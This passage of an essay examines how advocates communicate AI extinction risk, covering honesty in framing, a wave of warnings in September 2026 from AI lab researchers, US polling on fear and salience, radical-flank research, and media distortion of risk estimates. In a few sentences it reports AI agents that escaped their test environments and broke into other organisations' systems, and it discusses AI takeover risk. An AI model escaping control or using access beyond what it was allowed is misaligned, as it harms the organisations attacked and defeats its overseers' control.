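The order also raises a question of honesty. An advocate who worries about both jobs and extinction can truthfully start with jobs. But suppose the advocate would want to stop superintelligence even if it created millions of jobs. Letting worried workers believe that employment is the main reason would then mislead them, even if every sentence about employment were true. The workers might support a tax on automation but reject a worldwide ban, so they can't judge whether the speaker is on their side without knowing what the speaker wants.

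The speaker can easily remedy this by saying early on that the present harms matter and that extinction worries them more. This may lose some listeners, but it is better than having them find out later, especially since advocates have usually published their real reasons online.

Honesty also limits how much hope a speaker can offer. Witte's theory recommends offering a remedy that people believe in, but MIRI has called its own policy work very unlikely to succeed. Its staff can honestly say that a treaty would greatly reduce the danger if governments signed and enforced it, but not that one more email will probably save the world. A speaker who describes the Hugging Face incident should say both that AI agents escaped and broke into other companies' systems and that nobody has seen an AI try to wipe out humanity.

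## Worry, priority and action: the warnings of September 2026

Researchers who test messages in a survey can keep everything else the same, but in September 2026 much of the United States heard the warning of extinction within a few days, along with a lot of other alarming news about AI. Whether the warning worked depends on whether one measures changes in what people tell pollsters, how high they rank the issue among their other concerns (its salience), or what they do.

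### Eight days in September

*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published blog posts expressing worry about AI over the first weekend of the month. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in a post called "An Alien Mind" about AI that improves itself and about how poorly the world had prepared for it.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, not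 that it was fake. He thought it was too weak because researchers who see the hazards carry on, believing that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

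By 10 September, Coxon's post had 159 million views and Hubinger's reply had 41 million. By 25 September the thread had reached only 173 million, so over nine-tenths of those views came in about the first two days. The message changed as it spread. Cupp's *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*, in the Chicago Sun-Times, described a former AI executive who had warned that AI could end civilisation within a decade. This seems to merge the two men and leaves out Hubinger's odds.

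On 12 September, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries about AI intensifying in offices and at dinner tables. Within a few days, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Amodei made his case in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Calling for a slowdown was a real change from the statement he and Altman signed in 2023, which contained no policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also working on a body to set AI standards.

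Some members of Congress had acted before Coxon did. Earlier in the month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and instruct the government to seek international agreements to do the same. On 10 September, news broke that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. Common Dreams reported in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. President Trump opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China.

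### What people told the pollsters

In an online poll for POLITICO between 13 and 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. Of the respondents, 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The total of 63% made headlines, but the "moderate" group is hard to interpret, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% could both reasonably call the risk moderate.

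Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found even more concern, with 38% of Americans very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Given that wording, respondents could be somewhat concerned even if they thought the threat very unlikely.

In the same poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Coxon and Hubinger had been warning about AI that escapes everybody's control, so at least some of the public's fear was about a different danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), updated on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because people can worry about both dangers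 and still consider one of them worse.

On policy, the answers depended heavily on the choices pollsters offered. When Public First offered two positions, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, the most popular was to slow down, at 47%, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

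The public was clearest about wanting some control over AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll, published in October, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly the same share wanted it to protect workers. These results help advocates of compulsory testing more than advocates of a worldwide halt.

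### Why the percentages do not make a trend

Two polls from spring 2023 show how much the wording matters. YouGov asked Americans how likely various things were to wipe out humanity, without setting a time limit. AI was rated at least somewhat likely to do so by 44%, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 67% for world war. In April, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about the next 10 years, and only 9% considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely. For the next 50 years, 22% did.

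Pollsters were still asking different questions in 2026. In March, YouGov asked about the danger from "a technology", without specifying AI. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* on a poll for the magazine The Argument, in which 3,008 registered voters were asked whether extinction from AI was likely.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
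| YouGov, 2023 | Likelihood that AI will wipe out humanity, no time limit | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Likelihood of extinction from AI | 27% likely |
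| Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The near-tripling in the last column over the summer doesn't show that fear of extinction grew, because the polls asked different questions. The same person could tell The Argument in June that extinction was unlikely and tell Quinnipiac in September that the possibility concerned them, without having changed their mind. Similar comparisons could make the advocates appear to be losing. In 2023, 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research in the Rethink Priorities poll, and between 58% and 61% did in YouGov's. In September 2026, after all those views, Public First found 48%.

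Question wording can change poll results more than any news event. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. About three months later, Rethink Priorities worded the question differently, offered more answer options, and got 48%. It doubted its own result and suggested that the way people imagined AI might explain the gap.

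Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, which allows a direct comparison: would AI do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives? In March, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%. The month with the most prominent warnings in the history of the subject had no visible effect on this answer. However, the question was about daily life, and a person may reasonably expect AI to be useful day to day and still believe it will eventually kill them.

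YouGov also repeated its 2023 question about AI ending humanity. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. This is better evidence of a real increase, though the comparison covers more than three years and doesn't show how much of the increase happened in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, likewise found a political divide, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

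### A long way down the list

Before September, even voters who expected AI to drive humanity extinct rarely made it a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the share among all voters.

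Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical while voters see no effect on their own lives. He compared it to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning the ruling would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters.

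The polling firm Blue Rose Research measured salience by asking people which issue was the most important facing America. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in a survey from early 2026 (Blue Rose Research, 2026) and 30th out of 40 in March, in the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). In both cases it had gained importance faster than any other issue. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, dismissed the firm's AI survey as a messaging document for the Democratic Party because its last slide looked for the rhetoric that won Democrats most support. That is a good reason to be careful with the firm's questions about who is to blame for AI's effects, but it doesn't explain the low rankings, since a firm eager to use AI as an issue would have had reason to rank it higher.

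After the November elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI still came last. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, as putting AI's share at 1%. This doesn't show that salience fell from June's 6%, because voters can more easily name AI as one of two important issues than as the reason for their vote. But the 1% is hard to reconcile with the idea that Coxon and Hubinger had turned extinction into an election issue.

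People may have cared more than their votes showed, because a voter who feared superintelligence often had no obvious way to vote against it. Cupp thought neither party had worked out its position, and few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

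Climate change shows a similar gap. One commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion of AI polling, recalled a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and noted that green parties in Europe had not seen a huge surge in support. Another complained that asking people how concerned they are about something is likely to bias the result. Rethink Priorities thought such a question mixed up how likely the event is, how bad it would be and how anxious the person feels, so it asked how much people worried about AI in daily life. 72% said a little or not at all. Worry was less strongly associated with expecting extinction than with expecting AI to do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggested that people can picture losing a job more easily than human extinction.

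Making AI more political may not help either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries that presented people with competing political stories about AI, automation and the economy. The stories shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less likely to take part in political action and less willing to support extreme petitions. The experiments were about economic effects, so they give only a hint of how people would respond to warnings about extinction, but the result should worry advocates who want the public to demand a drastic treaty.

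### What people did

The clearest action against AI in 2026 was local. On 3 November, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot measure contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Places that voted for restrictions did not divide much by party.

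These voters had many reasons unrelated to superintelligence, including electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they were for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing that AI was doing. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School argued that AI executives' public warnings about jobs and other risks had added to these anxieties, so the advocates might deserve a little of the credit. A local ban may also slow AI slightly by making computing power harder to build. But a company can move a data centre to the next county, and people who voted to protect their water supply were not asking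 for a treaty.

Politicians had begun restricting data centres before Coxon resigned. According to Cupp, Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, promoted them in February but had signed an order restricting them by August. In September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused approvals for about 1,800 projects. Mamo read both changes as signs of public resistance, though he hadn't seen either governor's private polling.

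There is much less evidence of action driven by the fear of extinction itself. Protesters in San Francisco called for a slowdown that September, and the Chicago Sun-Times printed a photograph of them without estimating their number. Because a photograph can make a small group look like a crowd, the protest isn't good evidence, without a turnout figure, that 159 million views had produced a movement.

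The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not become law by early December. Newton had doubted in September that Congress would pass it, or that the administration would sign it if Congress did. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its two-year term ends in January, so the sponsors will have to start again.

Company heads went a little further than Congress. On 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continued. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. It was a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

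### Why this warning, after so many others

The public had already been turning against AI for months. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest drop among young adults. In August, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern among young adults was still rising and that jobs were a prominent worry. A poll in mid-September would probably have found plenty of alarm even if Coxon had never posted anything.

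Other events could also explain any effect the thread had. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face over the summer. Anthropic's own models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations, and the day after the thread Anthropic said it had hired the research group METR to investigate. On the day of the thread, as Live Science reported that month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. A reader could have found Hubinger's warning more believable that week simply because recent events had shown how capable AI was.

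The published polls don't show how much each of these causes contributed, and MIRI likewise couldn't separate its book's effect from that of that summer's news. The thread's effect on what journalists and politicians talked about is much easier to see than its effect on public opinion.

Newton gives several reasons why earlier warnings failed. AI companies were poor messengers because listeners could suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or trying to shape regulation in their own favour. The technology also seemed less serious then. In a 2022 talk, before Claude existed, Hubinger said he guessed that a model that thought it could kill us "just murders us", and he kept posting similar warnings for years. By September 2026, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and preparing for what could be the largest stock-market flotation ever.

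In February 2026 a safety researcher left Anthropic to study poetry, distressed about the pace of progress and the company's role in it. The resignation drew only minor attention. Coxon left the same company for similar reasons, but after the Hugging Face attack. This supports the view that incidents prepared the audience, as does Engagious's finding that its script persuaded conservatives better once it described the attack. But Coxon also differed from the February researcher in other ways. He had worked on making the models more capable, and he accused two companies by name. Companies usually dispute what departing staff say about them, but a senior colleague who was staying in his job publicly agreed with Coxon within hours.

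Some advocates hope for a *preference cascade*, a rapid change in what people say openly once they learn that others privately agree with them. Hubinger's reply looks like the start of one, although he had never hidden his opinion. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, and the real figure was 9%. If anything, people overestimated how common the fear was, so there was no large group of the public staying silent because they thought few others agreed. A cascade among company staff is more plausible. Before the thread, Clark reported that about 1,337 employees had asked the US to help them pace AI progress, and each new signature made the next one less risky.

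Luck must also have played a part. Newton, who writes about AI companies for a living and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, says Coxon's post did not make much of an impression on him when he first saw it.

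## Blunt and moderate ways of stating the risk

Hubinger's warning drew opposite complaints. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, thought it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear, as Gold (2026) recounts in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Others found Hubinger oddly relaxed about the possible death of everyone. Advocates disagree in much the same way. Some think they should say "everyone dies", while others prefer to warn of a serious chance of catastrophe and explain what to do first.

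Speakers can choose separately how alarming to sound and how much to ask for. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, told an audience in Toronto that November that for most of them an AI accident was "the most likely reason they will die" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Few advocates have put the risk more starkly. But according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he asked AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. MIRI asks for much more than this, a worldwide halt that could last decades.

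### The case for bluntness

Bluntness tells people what the speaker thinks. When Alexander was choosing AI safety groups to fund in 2024, he asked MIRI what it could offer that better-connected groups could not. By his account, MIRI answered "moral clarity". He writes that MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. A blunt claim is also easy to remember. Someone who has only seen the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can tell a friend what the book argues, which is not true of *The Precipice*.

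In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued in 2025 that many people who understand the danger are too cowardly about it, especially in Washington. He believes that listeners take their cues from the speaker, so a speaker who seems ashamed of worrying about extinction leads them to see the worry as shameful. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to be frank with an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a worry that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

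One official at one dinner is weak evidence, but Soares also had responses to advance copies of the book. He recalls asking only seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The blunt language did not put these people off. However, most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison.

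Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a message rather than its tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. His advice to treat the danger as obvious is harder to defend, because the danger isn't obvious to most listeners. A speaker who acts as if it were may make them feel foolish for asking a reasonable question.

Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose tougher rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly milder version might have survived, but Soares thought the bill had been too mild. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were describing regulation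 as a handicap in the race with China or a benefit to established firms, and he concluded that the warning about extinction hadn't reached them. He also wrote that asking for annual reports looked "fishy", because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for that.

Soares concedes that he and his friend could each fit the episode to what they already believed. Soares's reading seems weaker, since neither Cruz nor Vance had any say over a Californian bill. The friend later found the book's endorsements surprising but still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because an approach that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

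### The case for moderation

Most AI safety researchers don't believe that everyone will die, so they can't honestly say it. Alexander describes the typical view as a 5%, 15% or 30% chance of catastrophe, and guesses that MIRI's figure is between 95% and 99%. The moderates want to keep companies honest, study how AI systems form goals and be ready to act when the danger is clearer. He writes that MIRI regards this as wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid. That comparison is fair if alignment is nearly impossible with current methods, but if it is only difficult, honest companies that test their systems properly might manage it.

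An extreme demand is also easy to dismiss. Alexander points out that people constantly hear claims that would change everything if true, such as that falling sperm counts will soon make natural conception impossible. Few listeners can refute these claims, but hardly any rearrange their lives around them, and Alexander admits that he doesn't either. Ignoring such claims has sometimes been disastrous, as in the first weeks of COVID, but it has also protected people from terrible overreactions. When governments acted on the fear of overpopulation, they forcibly sterilised millions of people. A listener who dismisses a demand for a worldwide halt might still agree to compulsory testing.

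However, moderates may sound less moderate to outsiders than to one another. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) counted even "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of AI risk.

Journalists and readers also tend to attribute one person's opinion to a whole group. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then gave his personal estimate. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported this as a warning about what his company believes. That reading was understandable because he wrote "we", but colleagues who disagreed had no chance to object before millions had seen it.

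In November, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted Christiano as saying there was "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал repeated the figure in *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026). But *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) had already quoted almost the same sentence from a post by another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris. Christiano's own estimate that week was that an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Wilkins appears to have attributed Shlegeris's estimate to Christiano. That estimate is about twice Christiano's own, though it covers a wider range of disasters.

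### Three ways a blunt speaker might help

Advocates who favor bluntness often say that it changes what is politically possible. They may mean any of three different things:

- The *Overton window*, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, concerns which policies people can propose without being dismissed. A blunt speaker may widen it, so that commentators argue about a ban on superintelligence instead of laughing at it.
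- The *radical flank effect* is the change in support for a movement's moderates that its radicals cause. It can go in either direction. Moderates may look reasonable by comparison, or the public may hold the radicals against everyone in the movement.
- A *preference cascade* changes what people say openly, and nobody's private opinion has to change. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them.

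One event could have all three effects. After a senator proposes a ban on superintelligence, television hosts might start debating bans, another senator might see compulsory testing as a comfortable compromise, and a third might admit to having worried for years. But each effect needs its own evidence. For instance, a poll that shows growing support for testing doesn't show that anyone had been hiding their views.

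Cascades are especially hard to predict. Suppose ten senators all privately fear superintelligence. One will say so publicly even if no colleague has, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine, so all ten end up speaking. If the senator who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only the first senator speaks, although all ten are as worried as before.

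Soares's account of Congress suggests that some of the conditions for a cascade existed in 2025. Several members had praised the book in private, but none would yet endorse it publicly. ControlAI's experience in Britain, where the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, also fits the theory. But a reluctant politician may be waiting for a respected colleague to speak, not necessarily a radical one.

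### Radical flanks in other movements

The most relevant experiments are about animal rights and climate campaigns. For *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments, one on each, with 2,772 participants in total. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what participants read about a more radical group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed less radical. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

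For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and it tended to grow among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the study had no control group, because the whole country heard about the protest, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time.

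Such tactics usually reduce support for the radicals themselves. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its protesters used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalizing property.

These findings are less encouraging for MIRI than they first appear. In the experiments, radical tactics helped the moderates, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares make radical demands by conventional means, such as books, interviews and briefings. Stop AI, a protest group whose members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, is a closer match for Just Stop Oil. Friends of the Earth was also well known in Britain, while few voters could name a moderate AI safety group to support instead. Climate radicals and moderates largely agree about the science, but MIRI and AI safety moderates disagree about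 whether extinction is likely. A listener who notices that disagreement may trust both sides less.

### One belief, three statements

Suppose a researcher believes that there is a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years. The researcher could say:

- "There's a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years."
- "I'd put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at about 10%. Companies are trying to build AI that can outthink us, and nobody knows how to make it reliably do what we want. That number is a judgement, not a measurement, and people I respect would say 1% or 50%. I'd lower it if companies had to pass independent safety tests."
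- "AI will kill us all."

The bare number fits in a headline and is specific enough to dispute. But Gold objects that a probability implies expertise. When journalists hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Without a number, though, readers can interpret the risk very differently. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote of "a meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, which one reader could take to mean 2% and another 40%.

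Hubinger's post gave little more than the number, with an exclamation mark nearby. Wennerberg thought he presented human extinction like "a fun little factoid", in the tone one might use to mention that many colleagues play the card game *Magic: the Gathering*. A cheerful tone is poor evidence that Hubinger was insincere, because people who work on a grim subject for years often get used to it, but readers will still infer insincerity. They also missed some of his meaning. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards, but the headline left out both points.

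The longer statement answers Gold's objection by presenting the number as a judgement, and it gives listeners reasons they can question. But it takes about twenty seconds to say, and most people will not repeat it. Shlegeris's warning had a similar problem. His 20% included disruption from wars or the release of bioweapons, and Wennerberg complained that the danger was buried under "dry qualifiers". The phrase "dead or enslaved" then spread instead, under Christiano's name.

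Careful wording can get lost in press coverage. Christiano had said in Toronto that developing AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". Wilkins began his article by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds we get, which turned Christiano's estimate for the most reckless course into a best case. Christiano had stated the condition in the same sentence as the coin flip, so it's hard to see how he could have done more to prevent this.

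"AI will kill us all" has appeared on Stop AI's posters, and it is clear and shows that the people holding them are worried. But it would be false coming from our researcher, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and so expects humanity to survive. "AI could kill us all" would be true, but someone who put the odds at one in a million could say it too. It may work better to compare the risk to a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, which few people would board. In a long interview, the researcher should give the full statement. If there is only time for one sentence, putting "my best guess is" before the number adds only four words and answers much of Gold's complaint.

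### Bluntness, exaggeration and the book's title

A speaker exaggerates by claiming more than they believe. "AI will kill us all" is an exaggeration if the speaker thinks the chance of that is 10%, but merely blunt if they think it is 97%, even if they turn out to be wrong.

Some blunt statements are weaker than they sound. Christiano's remark about the most likely cause of death requires only that an AI accident be likelier than any other single cause. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada, yet it kills only about a quarter of Canadians. Christiano could therefore believe his remark and still expect most of his audience to die of something other than AI. The headline on Gibbs's report changed "most people in this room" to "you", which extends the claim to every reader, including elderly people, for whom it is less plausible.

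Speakers can also understate their beliefs. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him as saying he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. He may have had a longer period in mind for the higher figure. But if he would give officials a lower number than he believes, he would be misleading them, however prudent it sounded.

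The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is mostly blunt rather than exaggerated. If Yudkowsky and Soares are as confident as Alexander thinks, the title leaves out only a few percent of doubt. People normally speak this way, as when a parent tells a child that touching a live rail will kill them. Critics who call the title hyperbolic usually mean that they think its claim is false, not that it overstates what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

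The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition. MIRI's *The Problem* says that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's "current technical understanding or methods". In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a decades-long halt while people look for a safer way, so they don't believe that everyone dies no matter who builds superintelligence or when. The title also goes further than saying that superintelligence would be hard to control, since an AI that escaped control could conceivably leave some people alive.

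The title can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10%, either, because he was estimating the chance of extinction within a decade, while the title is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. A person could endorse both statements. For example, someone who gave superintelligence an 11% chance of arriving within ten years, and was 95% sure that it would kill everyone, would put the chance of extinction by that route at about 10%.

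The book's demands are as blunt as its title. Besides the treaty and the limits on AI chips, Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. As a last resort, they would have governments bomb a rogue state's data centres, even if that state threatened nuclear war in return. Alexander thinks this makes sense given what they believe, and resembles how governments already try to control nuclear weapons. But he wishes they had dwelt on it less, because hostile critics like to say that Yudkowsky wants to start nuclear wars. He would have said only that they would follow the usual approach to arms control.

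His version would have given those critics less to quote, but it would also have hidden the part of the treaty that voters most need to know about. An ordinary reader wouldn't learn from "the usual playbook" that the plan includes air strikes on a nuclear power. Alexander also complains, more usefully, that the authors describe in detail how the treaty would work but say much less about how to get countries to agree to it. They mainly ask leaders to signal that they are open to a treaty, which is a surprisingly mild request. Once enough major powers have done so, no country would put itself at a disadvantage by stopping. A head of government who put the risk at 10% could send that signal without endorsing the title.

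## How sensational framing costs credibility

*Sensational framing* presents a claim as more certain, more imminent or more lurid than the speaker's evidence supports. A claim can be alarming without it. *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, may have frightened readers, but it correctly gave the estimate Hubinger had written, a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

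Sensational framing also differs from exaggeration, in which speakers claim more than they believe. A sincere speaker can still make a danger sound closer than the evidence shows, and journalists can sensationalize a careful statement. In either case, the speaker may lose *source credibility*, the degree to which an audience considers a speaker competent and honest.

### What two researchers wrote and what readers saw

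In his resignation thread, Jacob Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He was describing what other people believed, and he gave no probability. Hubinger gave one, but it was his personal estimate and covered the ten years to September 2036.

*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years means about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the risk for that period. Chen's summary, just below the headline, kept the two men's statements separate. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) similarly combined them, following Coxon's date with Hubinger's "could kill all humans!"

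The same mistake appeared on television in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). The presenter, Geoff Bennett, read Coxon's words out accurately, but a few minutes later he credited Coxon with the estimate of roughly 10%. His guest, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, had already attributed that figure to one of Anthropic's top scientists but didn't correct Bennett. Ramkumar did stress how uncertain the researchers were, and said they did not necessarily consider extinction highly probable.

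Other outlets changed the tone or the certainty. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) put "Code Red" in its headline, a phrase that doesn't appear in the posts it quoted. Gura's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) at least kept the "could". Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) called the thread an "alarming rant" and said Coxon feared that unrestrained AI *will* make the *Terminator* films more documentary than fiction. Fortune's article on Coxon has two headlines, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) and *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, which omits the date.

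The computer scientist Cal Newport went furthest in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which presented a fear as a threat, although Hubinger had said nothing about wanting anyone to die. Newport also wrote that Anthropic's staff thought they "likely" couldn't prevent the catastrophe, though "more than 10%" does not mean "likely". He quoted Hubinger's post in full, so careful readers could see the difference.

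Journalists can also distort a claim by leaving out a condition. Paul Christiano wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he continued, "If that happens then most people could die." Chivers quoted only the last four words, so the forecast appeared unconditional.

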